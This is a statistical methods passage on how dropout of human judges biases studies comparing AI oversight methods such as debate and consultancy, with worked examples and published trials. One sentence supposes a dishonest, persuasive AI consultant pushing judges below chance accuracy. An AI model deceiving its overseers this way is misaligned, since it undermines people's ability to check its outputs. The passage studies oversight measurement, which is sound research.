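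Multi-session studies can check whether leavers differ from completers, because most leavers do some work before they go. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an online experiment that kept 94 of 113 people over many days of a game in which players choose whether to cooperate. The researchers compared each of the 19 dropouts with the 94 completers over the days that the dropout had played. Only one fell in the most extreme 5%, which is what chance would produce. With 19 leavers, though, a simple comparison of averages would reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. An oversight team using this method should make the comparison separately for each condition, because leavers who are typical overall could still be weak in one condition and strong in the other.

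### Giving every judge every method

A team can avoid much of the problem by having every judge use both methods, as Khan and colleagues did. The team then compares each judge's verdicts under debate with the same judge's verdicts under consultancy. If half the weak judges in the invented study quit, the average for each method rises to 73.3% and the gap stays at zero.

Li and Aral used this approach for part of their experiment. The same people saw different versions of a design, such as valid and hallucinated references, and the analysis gave each person a separate starting level of trust. A trusting person who left early therefore could not have created or hidden a difference between the versions. References increased trust whether or not they were valid.

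Dropout can still distort a within-judge comparison, because a judge who quits over consultancy leaves debate as well. The result describes only people who would stay under either method. Suppose half the judges are weak, and debate adds ten points for them and nothing for the rest. If half the weak judges quit, the comparison will show an average gain of 3.3 points instead of five.

The order of the methods can also reintroduce the bias. Suppose all 100 judges do consultancy first, and half of the weak ones leave before debate. Average accuracy across all verdicts is then 70% for consultancy and 73.3% for debate, which gives debate a false advantage. Restricting the comparison to judges who did both removes that advantage. But if practice raises everyone's accuracy by four points in the second half, debate will still appear four points better.

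The usual cure for practice is to have half the judges start with each method. Judges who do debate second show a four-point advantage for debate, those who do it first show a four-point disadvantage, and the two cancel. They cancel only if equal numbers finish. Suppose 50 judges start with each method, debate is exhausting, and only 25 of those who began with it return for the second half, compared with 45 of those who began with consultancy. The average advantage for debate among the 70 finishers is

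(45 × 4 − 25 × 4) / 70 = 1.1 points

although the methods are equally good. Calculating the gap separately for each order and then averaging the two results gives zero again. This works as long as practice helps equally in both directions. If judges learn to spot misleading quotations during debate and then use that skill in consultancy, but learn nothing comparable the other way round, the two orders will not cancel even with no dropout at all.

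Judges can also stay in the study but avoid one method, as METR's developers did when they left tasks unfinished after being told to work without AI. Suppose each judge receives 12 easy and 12 hard questions under each method, and is right on 80% of the easy questions they answer and 60% of the hard ones. Judges answer every debate question but skip a third of the hard consultancy questions because they can't decide when nobody contradicts the consultant. Consultancy then scores 72% and debate 70%. This gap is false because hard questions make up a smaller share of the consultancy answers, and it appears even though no judge dropped out and each judge is compared with themselves.

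If the same questions are hard for everyone, the team can correct the comparison by rotating questions between the methods and estimating each question's difficulty separately. This correction fails when judges skip the questions they personally find hard. For example, a question about tides might be easy for sailors and hard for the other judges. If the others tend to skip it under consultancy but not under debate, the consultancy verdicts on it would come mostly from sailors, while the debate verdicts would come from all the judges.

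## How does intention-to-treat analysis treat judges who leave?

When some judges leave a study comparing two oversight methods, the researchers have to decide whose results to count. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps all judges in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they finished. Per-protocol analysis includes only the judges who attended and followed the rules as planned.

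In the invented study with 40 judges and six weekly sessions, an intention-to-treat analysis includes all 20 judges assigned to debate and all 20 assigned to consultancy, even the no-shows and the two judges the team removed for answering too fast. It would also include a consultancy judge who looked up every story online. It excludes the two replacements from the waiting list because they were not randomly assigned.

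The number of judges in the per-protocol analysis depends on how many sessions the team requires them to attend. If the team requires 90% of the sessions in a six-session study, judges must attend all six, so the two debate judges who missed a week are also excluded. That leaves 15 judges in debate and 13 in consultancy.

### Why count people who did no work?

Dropout can undo the balance that random assignment creates. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps the groups comparable by counting every judge in the group they were assigned to, whatever they do afterwards. A per-protocol analysis selects judges by their later behaviour, so its groups may no longer be comparable.

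However, an intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of assigning people to a method, which can be smaller than the effect of using it. If a fifth of the debate judges read only one side and gain nothing, a ten-point benefit for the others becomes an average benefit of eight points. An organisation that plans to introduce debate should expect the eight-point benefit unless it can get people to read both sides.

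The tutorial *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data* also describes as-treated analysis, which groups people by the treatment they actually received. A consultancy judge who obtained the debate transcripts would then count as a debate judge. Such a judge is probably more motivated than average, so this approach also breaks up the randomly assigned groups.

### The verdicts that nobody gave

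Intention-to-treat analysis counts every judge in the group they were assigned to, but it doesn't provide verdicts for those who leave. By session six of the invented study, three of the 20 debate judges and seven of the 20 consultancy judges have no verdicts to score. The team should still average over all 20 judges in each group, so it needs a rule or a statistical model to assign a score to each missing judge.

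Statisticians disagree on whether an analysis with missing data counts as intention-to-treat. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a guideline for reporting randomised trials, requires the analysis to include everyone who was randomised and to keep them in their assigned groups. Filling in missing data with estimates meets both conditions, but it avoids bias only under strong assumptions about the missing data. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis* instead treats missing data as a separate problem, and requires only that people who do have data stay in their assigned groups. This second definition seems clearer, as long as researchers also explain how they handled everyone else.

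In practice, the label "intention-to-treat" covers very different analyses. The protocol for *TaILOR*, an arthritis trial, calls its main analysis intention-to-treat although it will use only participants with available outcomes. By that standard, the invented team could compare 17 debate judges with 13 consultancy judges and still call the analysis intention-to-treat. Other trials fill in missing outcomes. *A systematic review of randomised controlled trials in rheumatoid arthritis* covers 51 trials, all of which had missing values in their main outcome and reported some version of intention-to-treat analysis. Typically, 17% of the main outcome data in those analyses was filled in.

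### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial from 2025 that shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. The trial, run by the research nonprofit Active Site, tested whether AI models helped beginners with laboratory work. Participants were not scored on judging AI answers, and the models are now out of date. But the trial made similar demands to a long oversight study, with 39 four-hour sessions, and the paper gives enough detail to trace the people who left.

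The team randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. Participants received hourly pay, plus a bonus if they completed the protocol, and those who withdrew kept what they had earned. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions, 64 in each group. The other 25 left early or missed too many sessions.

The main outcome was success at three core tasks, which only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group achieved (P = 0.759). All nine were regular attenders, so the choice of analysis makes almost no difference to that result. The choice matters more for cell culture, one of the secondary tasks.

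| Success at cell culture | AI group | Internet group | Difference | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |
| Excluded for low attendance | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | −1.3 points | |

The last row is the first row minus the second. The excluded people did about equally badly in both groups, and removing them takes out 21 failures and only four successes, so both success rates go up. The gap between the groups also widens, because the comparison no longer includes people who rarely succeeded with or without AI.

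This moves the result across the usual 0.05 threshold, but the evidence barely changed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 28.1 points for everyone assigned and from 1.5 to 31.8 points for the attenders. Both P-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test on the attenders would give a P-value of about 0.05. The team also tested four secondary tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If AI made no difference and the tasks were unrelated, the chance of at least one P-value below 0.05 would be up to 19%.

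The researchers planned the analysis of attenders before they knew the main result. They registered the trial before it began and a full analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. The plan made the analysis of everyone assigned the primary one and the per-protocol analysis a supporting one. A committee of three outsiders, who didn't know the groups either, decided who qualified as an attender. The P-value of 0.059 is therefore the one the team had committed to. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives only the success rates for everyone assigned.

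The attendance rule also counted anyone who finished all five of the trial's tasks early as an attender, however many sessions they then missed. Including people because they succeeded would automatically raise the attenders' success rate and favour whichever group had more early finishers. It can hardly have mattered in this trial, because the attenders averaged 38.9 sessions out of 39.

Hong and colleagues describe the pay in their methods but not why people left. Two members of the AI group withdrew within 48 hours without trying the AI models. Seven people in the internet group have no exit survey, either because they declined it when they withdrew or because the team lost touch with them. Most of the 25 excluded people can't have left so quickly. Participants averaged about 37 sessions overall, which implies that the excluded people attended roughly 27 sessions each, all of which the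 per-protocol analysis discards.

### What is an unmade judgement worth?

Anyone who left the Active Site trial without a successful cell culture had not succeeded, so the team could count that person as a failure without guessing. Oversight studies have no such rule, because a judge who leaves after session three has not answered the session six questions, correctly or incorrectly.

In the earlier example of 40 judges, skill never changes but the weaker judges leave faster. About 22 are left at session six, so 45% of that session's verdicts are missing. The group's accuracy then depends on how each missing verdict is scored.

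| A missing verdict counts as | Accuracy at session six | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the team leaves it out | 74% | How accurate are the people who are still judging? |
| The score the judge would have had | 70% | How accurate would the whole group be if everyone had stayed? |
| A guess, right half the time | 63% | How accurate are the decisions if a coin settles whatever nobody judged? |
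| Wrong | 41% | What share of all the assigned questions did judges get right? |
| An abstention, passed to an expert who is right 95% of the time | 83% | How accurate are judges and expert together? |

None of these figures is a mistake. An organisation that replaces people who leave may want the 74%, if its replacements last as well as the survivors did. The 70% is the natural target for research on how well people in general can judge AI outputs. It is known here only because the example is invented, and a real team would have to estimate it.

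Counting a missing verdict as a coin flip lowers measured accuracy more for more accurate judges. If the judge would have been right 80% of the time, expected accuracy on each missed question falls by 30 percentage points, compared with 10 points for a judge who would have been right 60% of the time. This reflects the real loss if a coin flip would replace the judge, but few organisations would work that way.

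The 41% figure is appropriate when an unchecked output does as much harm as a wrongly approved one. For example, if a company releases every AI-written medical answer that no reviewer has rejected, a reviewer who has quit catches no errors.

Treating missing verdicts as abstentions gives an accuracy of 83%, which is higher than it would be if nobody had left, because an expert answers the questions that less accurate judges would have answered. By this measure, a method could score well by driving its judges away. The accuracy is meaningful only alongside the share of questions the expert now handles, which is 45%, because scalable oversight is meant to reduce the need for that expert.

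All the rules that assign a fixed value have the same form:

score = share of verdicts made × accuracy of those verdicts + share missing × credit for a missing verdict

When a study compares two methods, the credit given for missing verdicts can determine which one scores higher. Suppose debate keeps 70% of its judges, who are right 85% of the time at the last session, and consultancy keeps 90%, who are right 78% of the time. With no credit for missing verdicts, debate scores 59.5% and consultancy 70.2%. With 50% credit, as for a guess, debate scores 74.5% and consultancy 75.2%. Debate scores higher once the credit exceeds 53.5%, and it leads by seven points if missing verdicts are excluded. A team that has already seen the results can therefore choose a rule that favors the method it prefers.

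### Five ways to state the question

Drug trials have the same problem, and regulators have agreed on names for the options. These names appear in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the FDA's edition of a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The guideline, usually called ICH E9(R1), asks researchers to define their estimand before they design the trial, including how to handle intercurrent events. These are events after treatment begins that change what a later measurement means or prevent it. The standard example is a patient who stops taking the drug, and a judge who gives up on debate is a close match.

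A composite strategy makes the event part of the result. Examples are counting a missing verdict as wrong, or as a guess when the guess serves as a penalty for leaving. The team doesn't have to assume anything about how the missing judges would have done, but it is harder to say what the score means. FDA says that a score for failure should reflect how little the patient benefited, so a death might deserve a different score from a decision to stop treatment because of side effects. Likewise, a judge who quit because the transcripts were unbearable shows something about debate that a judge who moved house does not. The guideline allows different strategies for different events, so a team could count the first judge as a failure and estimate what the second would have scored, provided it asks people why they are leaving.

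A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened without the event, as with the 70% in the table. "If everyone had stayed" is incomplete until the researchers say what would have kept people there. If the team had doubled the pay, the bored judges might have stayed but skimmed, and their accuracy would then not have been the 60% or 80% they managed while they were interested. The FDA describes the effect "if all subjects had been able to continue" as not well defined without a thorough discussion of the conditions under which they would have continued.

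Hong and colleagues used a hypothetical strategy in a second analysis of cell culture, which measured how soon people succeeded. This analysis censored people who left, meaning that it stopped following them on the day they left and treated their result as unknown. The success-rate analysis had counted the same people as failures. Censoring usually assumes that leavers would have had the same chance of success afterwards as people who were still working. Under that assumption, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner (P = 0.02). Both ways of handling leavers were in the plan, and the timing analysis also uses more information, so the treatment of leavers is not the only reason for its lower P-value. But if people left because they were making no progress, the assumption overstates their chances.

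With a treatment policy strategy, researchers use everyone's final result, whatever happened during the study. This strategy is the closest match to intention-to-treat analysis, and Hong and colleagues named it as their strategy for success rates. It works best when researchers can still measure people who have stopped treatment. A patient can stop taking a pill and still come in for a blood test, so the FDA distinguishes stopping treatment, which is an intercurrent event, from leaving the study, which creates missing data. In the Active Site trial, stopping treatment and leaving the study usually happened together, because nobody could succeed at a task without coming to the laboratory. Leaving therefore amounted to failure, and the strategy worked in practice much like a composite strategy.

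Most oversight studies also have this problem, because a judge who leaves stops using debate and giving verdicts at the same time. Studies of training are an exception. If a study tests whether six weeks of debate make people better at judging on their own, the team can ask judges who left in week two to take the same final test as everyone else.

A while-on-treatment strategy uses each judge's results up to the point of leaving. In the 40-judge example, the average of the judges' accuracy rates is 70%, because nobody's skill changes. But a method can score well on this measure while wearing people out quickly. If judges answer eight questions a week, a judge who is right 85% of the time and quits after two weeks gives about 14 correct verdicts, while one who is right 80% of the time and stays six weeks gives about 38. The FDA asks researchers who use this strategy to also report how long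 people stayed.

The remaining option is a principal stratum strategy, which restricts the question to one type of person, such as judges who would stay under either method. These are the judges Lee bounds apply to. Researchers can't identify them by looking at who stayed, because a judge who finished debate might have quit if assigned to consultancy.

Researchers outside drug development have been slow to adopt these distinctions. According to *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, trials of internet-delivered treatments use them too little. These trials are much closer to oversight studies than drug trials are.

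### When leavers make two methods look alike

Intention-to-treat analysis is cautious when researchers hope to show that a new method is better. If the method really is better, people who abandon it pull its results towards those of the old one, so a difference that survives is more convincing. But when researchers hope to find no difference, the same pull favours their conclusion, so the analysis is no longer cautious. An AI developer might want to show, for example, that a cheap form of oversight is nearly as good as an expensive one.

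Suppose judges would be right 80% of the time with the expensive method and 70% with the cheap one. If 40% of each group leaves regardless of skill, and the team scores missing verdicts as guesses that are right half the time, the results are 68% and 62%, and the ten-point gap shrinks to six. If the developer had promised to accept any gap under seven points, the cheap method would pass because so many judges had quit. The FDA likewise warns that in drug trials meant to show equivalence, patients who stop treatment can make two different drugs look alike.

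### The accuracy of people who do the work

The best argument for per-protocol results is that a company paying people to check AI outputs wants to know how accurate its current reviewers are. Reviewers who have quit no longer decide cases, so an average that scores them as if they had tossed a coin doesn't measure this. The argument also has some force for the Active Site trial. People worry about AI assistance in biology partly because of what a determined person might do with it, and such a person probably wouldn't give up after two days.

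Such a figure is fine for a single method as long as readers know whom it describes. It becomes a problem when a team compares two methods, because the method may have affected who came back. Among the regular attenders in the Active Site trial, 71% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 16% of those excluded. Some people may have left because they were failing, while others may have failed because they ran out of time, since half the internet group needed more than 45 days to succeed. If AI kept some struggling people going, or frustrated some capable ones into leaving, the 64 attenders in one group were not comparable to the 64 in the other.

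The equal numbers don't rule this out, so it helps to compare the people who left each group. Participants in the trial rated their earlier experience of biology on a 30-point survey, and the published averages imply that the excluded people scored about 7 in the AI group and about 5 in the internet group. These averages rest on about ten people each, and earlier experience didn't predict success at cell culture, so the difference probably did no harm. Nonverbal reasoning did predict success, but the team tested it only at the end of the study, when just 127 people were there to take the test, so nobody can tell whether the two groups lost equally able people.

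The FDA is sceptical of per-protocol analysis for this reason. Comparing people who completed one treatment with people who completed another does not give the effect for people who would tolerate either, and may not correspond to any sensible estimand. The cut-off can also be arbitrary. Someone who attended 34 of the 39 Active Site sessions (87%) would be excluded unless they had finished every task.

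An organisation that cares about working reviewers still needs to know how many people to recruit to get them. In the comparison where debate kept 70% of its judges at 85% accuracy and consultancy kept 90% at 78%, debate leads by seven points in the per-protocol analysis. To have 20 judges working in the last week, the organisation would need to start with about 29 people in debate and 22 in consultancy. Whether the extra accuracy justifies recruiting seven more people depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

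## What can be concluded when judgements are missing?

To estimate how accurate its judges would have been if everyone had stayed, a team has to account for the missing verdicts. It can predict them from what it recorded about the judges, or it can calculate bounds on accuracy by considering every value the missing verdicts might have taken. Predictions give a single figure but depend on an assumption about why people left. Bounds need weaker assumptions but are often too wide to answer the question.

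### Why is the score missing?

Scores are missing completely at random when the loss is unrelated to the judges or their scores. If a server fault erases a random tenth of the scores from session four, the remaining scores are a random sample of the full set. Their mean is still an unbiased estimate of the full set's mean, but it is less precise.

Scores can be missing at random even when dropout depends on things the team recorded. Suppose judges who score below 60% in the first two sessions are three times as likely to quit as the others, but that among judges with the same early scores, those who quit would have done as well later as those who stayed. The raw average at session six is then too high. The team can correct it by using the later scores of the low scorers who stayed to estimate how the low scorers who left would have done.

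Scores are missing not at random when, even among judges with identical records, the chance that a score is missing depends on what the score would have been. Suppose two judges have each answered 12 of their first 16 questions correctly. One opens session three, finds that the transcripts no longer make sense, and quits instead of guessing. That judge's score would have been low, but nothing in the earlier records distinguishes the two judges.

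The collected data can't show whether scores are missing at random, so any argument about this has to rest on how people decided to leave. Early session scores help most when the judges saw them. If the team reveals the right answers after each session and a judge quits out of discouragement, the data include the scores that led to the decision, as in the earlier example of judges who quit after getting four or fewer of eight questions right. Early scores help less when judges never learn how they did and leave because they privately feel lost, or when they leave because their careful reading got them a better job.

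### Letting stayers stand in for leavers

In the example of 40 judges whose skill never changes, about 22 remain at session six. They average 74.1%, while the full group would have averaged 70%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this difference by giving more weight to the remaining judges who were less likely to stay.

Suppose the team knows from an entry test which judges are strong. It estimates each judge's chance of staying, which is 77.4% for strong judges and 32.8% for weak ones. It then weights each remaining judge by one divided by that chance, or 1.29 for a strong judge and 3.05 for a weak one. The 15.5 strong judges who remain then count as 20, as do the 6.6 weak ones, and the weighted average is 70%.

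The correction costs some precision, because a few weak judges now carry half the result. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted judges that would be as informative:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here it comes to about 18, compared with the 22 who are present.

Real entry tests are noisy. If the team has only the results of a 24-question test, weighting lowers the estimate from 74.1% to about 71.7%, which leaves more than a third of the error. A strong judge with bad luck on the test can get the same score as a weak judge with good luck, but the strong judge is more likely to stay, so the data are not quite missing at random given the test score alone. Weighting also fails if some kind of judge never stays, because there are no remaining judges of that kind to give extra weight to.

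*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* shows how weighting can affect a published result. The study included 1,042 people who believed a conspiracy theory about the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American activist, and an AI argued against the theory with about half of them. A month later, 85.7% of that group and 81.6% of the others returned for a follow-up survey. Among those who returned, the AI group scored 3.33 points lower on a 0–100 scale of belief in other popular conspiracy theories (p = 0.044).

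The researchers then estimated each participant's chance of returning, separately for the AI group and the rest, from eight ratings of belief and trust in the first survey along with age, education, party, belief in God and trust in AI. The resulting weights ran from 1.01 to 2.15, so the 872 returners still gave an effective sample size of about 862. The weighted effect was 2.34 points and no longer significant (p = 0.16). The estimate changed by one point, less than its standard error, so this is weak evidence that selective return had created the effect, but it does show that the effect was too fragile to rely on.

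The same paper includes a case in which weighting could not make up for dropout. In an earlier experiment about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, 27 believers quit before giving their second set of ratings. None of them came back for the follow-up, so no returning participant's answers could be weighted to represent them.

Song (2026), in *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research*, objects that weighting gives a treatment effect only for people who stayed. This objection seems too strong when data are missing at random, because the weights are meant to make the stayers resemble everyone who was randomly assigned. In the Kirk follow-up, weighting reduced the largest gap between returners and the full group on any of 13 recorded traits from 0.07 standard deviations to 0.01.

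### Predicting the missing scores

Multiple imputation fills in the missing scores instead of reweighting the existing ones. The team uses data from the judges who stayed to fit a model that predicts session-six accuracy from early scores, format and any other relevant variables. For each missing score, the team draws a random value from the model's predicted distribution. It then analyses the completed dataset as if nothing were missing. It repeats the process perhaps 20 times with fresh draws and averages the results.

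The repetition keeps the team honest about how little it knows. If it simply inserted its best guess, the analysis would treat that guess as a real observation. With m completed datasets, the uncertainty of the averaged result is

total variance = average variance within a dataset + (1 + 1/m) × variance of the results between datasets

Suppose the estimated gap between debate and consultancy has a variance of 25 within each of 20 datasets, and the 20 estimates have a variance of 4. The total variance is 25 + 1.05 × 4 = 29.2, so the standard error is 5.4 points instead of 5.

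Imputation relies on the data being missing at random, given the variables in the model, and on the model roughly matching the distribution of the data. Song tested a popular imputation program that models outcomes as a bell curve, using simulated outcomes that did not follow one. The program's 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The test was severe because it estimated the effect on each individual who had left, whereas imputation is usually used to estimate an average. The result is still relevant to scores out of eight, which do not follow a bell curve either.

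A mixed model needs no filled-in values. The learning-curve model that treats judges' starting levels as random draws is one example. It uses every session that each judge attended, and a judge's early results tell it something about the sessions that judge missed. In a simple version with no learning,

expected later accuracy = group average + reliability × (judge's early average − group average)

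Reliability is the share of the variation in early scores that comes from differences in skill. In the 40-judge group, it is about 0.55 after 24 questions. A judge who got 60% of those questions right, in a group averaging 70%, would therefore have an expected accuracy of about 64.5%.

The assumption is again that scores are missing at random, given the results and traits in the model. When a mixed model and an imputation model use the same information, they usually give similar estimates. Imputation makes it easier to use extra information, such as falling reading times, that the team doesn't want in its final comparison. Neither method corrects a wrong assumption about learning, such as assuming that everyone improves at the same rate when slow learners leave first.

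### Carrying an old score forward

A simpler rule is to reuse the last score of anyone who drops out. In the two conspiracy experiments, participants rated a theory before and after a conversation of about seven minutes. When someone quit between the two ratings, the researchers set the missing second rating equal to the first. They acknowledge that this assumes the AI had no effect on those who quit.

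Treating people with no second rating as unmoved is fairly safe in that setting. Of the believers in the Trump experiment who talked to the AI about the theory, about 10% have no second rating. If the AI would have persuaded them as much as the others, the rule shrinks the estimated effect by roughly a tenth. It would exaggerate the effect only if the conversation had strengthened their beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which reports a pair of closely related experiments, instead left out the 38 and 26 people who had no second rating. They were under 3% of otherwise eligible participants in each experiment, so the choice makes little difference there.

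The rule works much worse when judges are learning. Suppose everyone starts at 70% accuracy and gains two points a session, reaching 80% by session six in both debate and consultancy. Debate keeps all its judges, but 40% of consultancy judges leave after session two, when their accuracy is 72%. Carrying that figure forward gives consultancy 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 72 = 76.8%. Debate appears 3.2 points better only because the leavers' accuracy is held at 72%. If judges were instead becoming less accurate as they tired, the same rule would make the format that lost judges look better than it is.

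Carrying the last score forward also keeps scores that were low by chance. In the example where every judge is right 75% of the time and quits after a poor session, about 45% of judges have quit by session six, and their last scores average around 46%. Carrying those scores forward gives a group average of 62%, although nobody's accuracy has changed. Leaving out the judges who quit would have given 75%. An oversight team has no good reason to carry scores forward when it could use a mixed model with the same data.

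### Ten debate judges and eight of ten consultancy judges

Methods that assume less about the missing judgements give a range of estimates. Suppose a team assigns ten judges to debate and ten to consultancy. All ten debate judges finish, scoring 50%, 55%, 60% and so on up to 95%, with an average of 72.5%. Eight consultancy judges finish, with an average of 68%, and two leave. The raw gap is 4.5 points in favour of debate.

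Worst-case bounds come from setting the two missing scores to their highest and lowest possible values. If both judges would have scored 100%, the consultancy average is (8 × 68 + 2 × 100) / 10 = 74.4%, and debate is 1.9 points behind. If both would have scored zero, the average is 54.4% and debate is 18.1 points ahead. The true gap for these 20 people lies within this range, regardless of why the two judges left.

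Zero is a very pessimistic score on two-option questions, where guessing gives 50%. If the team assumes that neither judge would have done worse than guessing, the upper limit falls from 18.1 points to 8.1. That assumption may not hold in oversight work, because a persuasive and dishonest consultant can push a judge's accuracy below chance.

Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee published in 2009, compare the formats only for judges who would finish under either one. All ten debate judges finished, but only 80% of consultancy judges did, so about two of the ten debate judges must be people who would have quit consultancy. The team can't tell which two, so it calculates the debate average once without the two best judges and once without the two worst. The first average is 67.5%, which is 0.5 points below consultancy, and the second is 77.5%, which is 9.5 points above it.

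The general rule for the share to remove is

share trimmed = (higher retention − lower retention) / higher retention

and the trimming always applies to the group that kept more of its members.

Tipping-point analysis finds what the missing scores would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For the gap to disappear, the two missing judges would have had to average 90.5%. Only one of the ten debate judges did that well. If the two had been scoring around 60% before they left, few readers would believe that they would have averaged 90.5% had they stayed.

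| Method | Gap (debate minus consultancy) | Who the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the missing judges | 4.5 points | Whoever finished |
| Predict both missing scores at 60% from early sessions | 6.1 | All 20 judges |
| Lee bounds | −0.5 to 9.5 | Judges who would finish under either format |
| Worst-case bounds, nobody below 50% | −1.9 to 8.1 | All 20 judges |
| Worst-case bounds | −1.9 to 18.1 | All 20 judges |

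In a larger study, the team can also calculate how well the missing judges would have to score for the gap to lose statistical significance. With 200 judges per format, the same retention and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 4.5-point gap would be significant. It would lose significance if the missing consultancy judges would have averaged about 76%, eight points above those who stayed. That is much more plausible than the 90.5% needed to close the gap.

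Recruiting more judges makes the estimate more precise but does not narrow the Lee bounds. With 200 judges per format and the same pattern of scores, the bounds would still run from −0.5 to 9.5 points, because they depend on the share of judges lost. Informative entry scores can narrow them. Suppose an entry test had correctly split each group into a stronger and a weaker half, and consultancy had lost one judge from each half. The team could then trim one debate judge from each half, instead of the two best or the two worst overall, and the bounds would narrow to between 2 and 7 points.

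### When would judges break the rule behind Lee bounds?

Lee bounds depend on monotonicity, the assumption that a format can affect retention in only one direction. In the example, this means that everyone who would finish consultancy would also finish debate, though some people might finish only if assigned to debate.

Judges broke this rule in the earlier example with equal dropout, where debate lost 20 weak judges and consultancy lost 20 strong ones. Because retention was equal, there is nothing to trim, and the Lee bounds give a single value, the false gap of five points. Worst-case bounds for the same study run from −16 to 24 points, which includes the true value of zero but is too wide to be of much use.

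When the rule holds, Lee bounds contain the true effect. In the earlier example with unequal dropout, where debate kept 90 judges and consultancy kept 70, the bounds run from −5.7 points to zero. The true effect is at one end of that range because the 20 judges who stayed only in debate were among the weakest.

Complete retention in a small group is weak evidence that a format drives nobody away. If a quarter of all judges would quit debate, all ten judges in a group would still stay in about one study out of 18.

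The conspiracy experiments give a further reason for caution. In the Trump experiment, fewer believers finished when the AI discussed the conspiracy theory (89.8%) than when it discussed an irrelevant topic (97.7%). In the Kirk experiment, slightly more finished when it discussed the conspiracy theory (97.2% against 96.5%). The researchers followed the usual practice of using the data to decide which way the conversation affected dropout, so they assumed that debunking could only make people drop out in the Trump experiment and could only make them stay in the Kirk experiment. The small difference in the Kirk experiment could be chance, but a team should still be able to say in advance which format people will find harder to finish, and why nobody would find the other one harder.

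### Bounds on real experiments

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* reports the case closest to judging AI outputs. Participants rated how believable 20 true and false claims were on a scale from 1 to 7, and an AI had written all the false ones. The main outcome was how much higher a person rated the true claims than the false ones. Between 83% and 93% of people completed the experiment, depending on the briefing they received.

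The full briefing on persuasion strategies raised the outcome by 0.23 points compared with no briefing. To bound this effect, the researchers assumed that a briefing could discourage people from finishing but not encourage them to, which seems reasonable for extra reading. Of the 169 people in each group, 145 finished with the full briefing and 155 with none. The researchers therefore removed the ten highest outcomes from the 155 (6.5%) and then, separately, the ten lowest. The resulting bounds were 0.05 and 0.43 points.

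Both limits are above zero, so if the assumption holds, dropout alone can't explain the improvement, though chance still could. The 95% confidence interval that allows for both dropout and chance runs from −0.28 to 0.76, and the original difference was not significant either. Bounds that exclude zero are therefore not the same as a significant result. The researchers could not tighten the bounds by trimming within demographic groups, because they lacked demographic data for nearly everyone who quit.

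In the Trump experiment, the effect was larger and the trimming was heavier, at 8% to 10%. Believers who discussed the theory with the AI ended 9.1 points lower than those who discussed something irrelevant, with bounds of 7.5 and 12.0 points and a confidence interval that also excluded zero. They ended 4.6 points lower than those who read a list of facts, with bounds of 1.8 and 9.0 points. The confidence interval for this second comparison ran from 13.9 points lower to 3.5 points higher, partly because only 96 believers had read the list.

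Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) had to trim far more in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*. In their study, 388 employees of the retailer Gap used Microsoft's AI assistant to write business documents. The study shows how the size of an effect determines whether bounds are useful, although the employees were not judging AI answers. In the first task, some pairs worked however they liked, while others had to discuss the plan on a video call and then have the AI draft it from the transcript.

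Each group had 97 pairs. In the group working freely, 93 pairs produced a document, compared with 71 in the group following the procedure. Documents from the second group scored 4.96 points lower out of a possible 22, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. Equalising the completion rates meant trimming 22 of the 93 free pairs (23.7%), which gave bounds of 3.3 and 7.0 points lower. The confidence interval around the smaller bound still excluded zero, so a difference this large can remain detectable after nearly a quarter of one group is trimmed.

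The second task compared two kinds of training for employees working alone. After basic training, 123 of 194 people submitted a document, compared with 87 of 194 after training to treat the AI as a "thought partner". This time the researchers had to trim 36 of the 123 (29%), and the bounds ran from −1.6 to 1.9 points out of 20.

The share of perfect scores shows why the range was so wide. It was 76 of 123 (62%) after basic training and 67 of 87 (77%) after thought-partner training. The bounds require removing 36 people from the basic-training group, which leaves 87. If all 36 had perfect scores, 40 of the remaining 87 (46%) would have one, and thought-partner training would be 31 points ahead. If none of them did, the share would be 76 of 87 (87%), and thought-partner training would be ten points behind. Under monotonicity, the bounds also apply only to the roughly 45% of employees who would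 have submitted something after either training.

Bounds address only missing documents. The free pairs worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so tiredness could explain some of the first result. Farach and colleagues argue that the effect of time of day would have to be about three times larger than in laboratory research to explain all of it. An AI model also graded the documents and tended to give longer ones higher grades. Adjusting for length cut the difference by a third.

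### What twenty judges can and cannot support

With ten judges per format, chance creates more uncertainty than the two missing people. If consultancy scores vary about as much as debate scores, the 95% confidence interval for the 4.5-point gap runs from about −11 to 20 points before accounting for dropout. Accounting for dropout with Lee bounds widens the interval to roughly −15 to 25 points. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of around 20 points.

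A pool of 20 judges is also too small to support a model of who leaves. The Kirk follow-up could estimate the chance of returning using 170 non-returners, while the invented study has two leavers. A weighting model fitted to two people would mostly reflect their quirks. Multiple imputation would have to use the eight consultancy judges who stayed to estimate how early scores predict later ones. A mixed model does somewhat better because it uses every verdict, but its information about leaving still comes from only two people.

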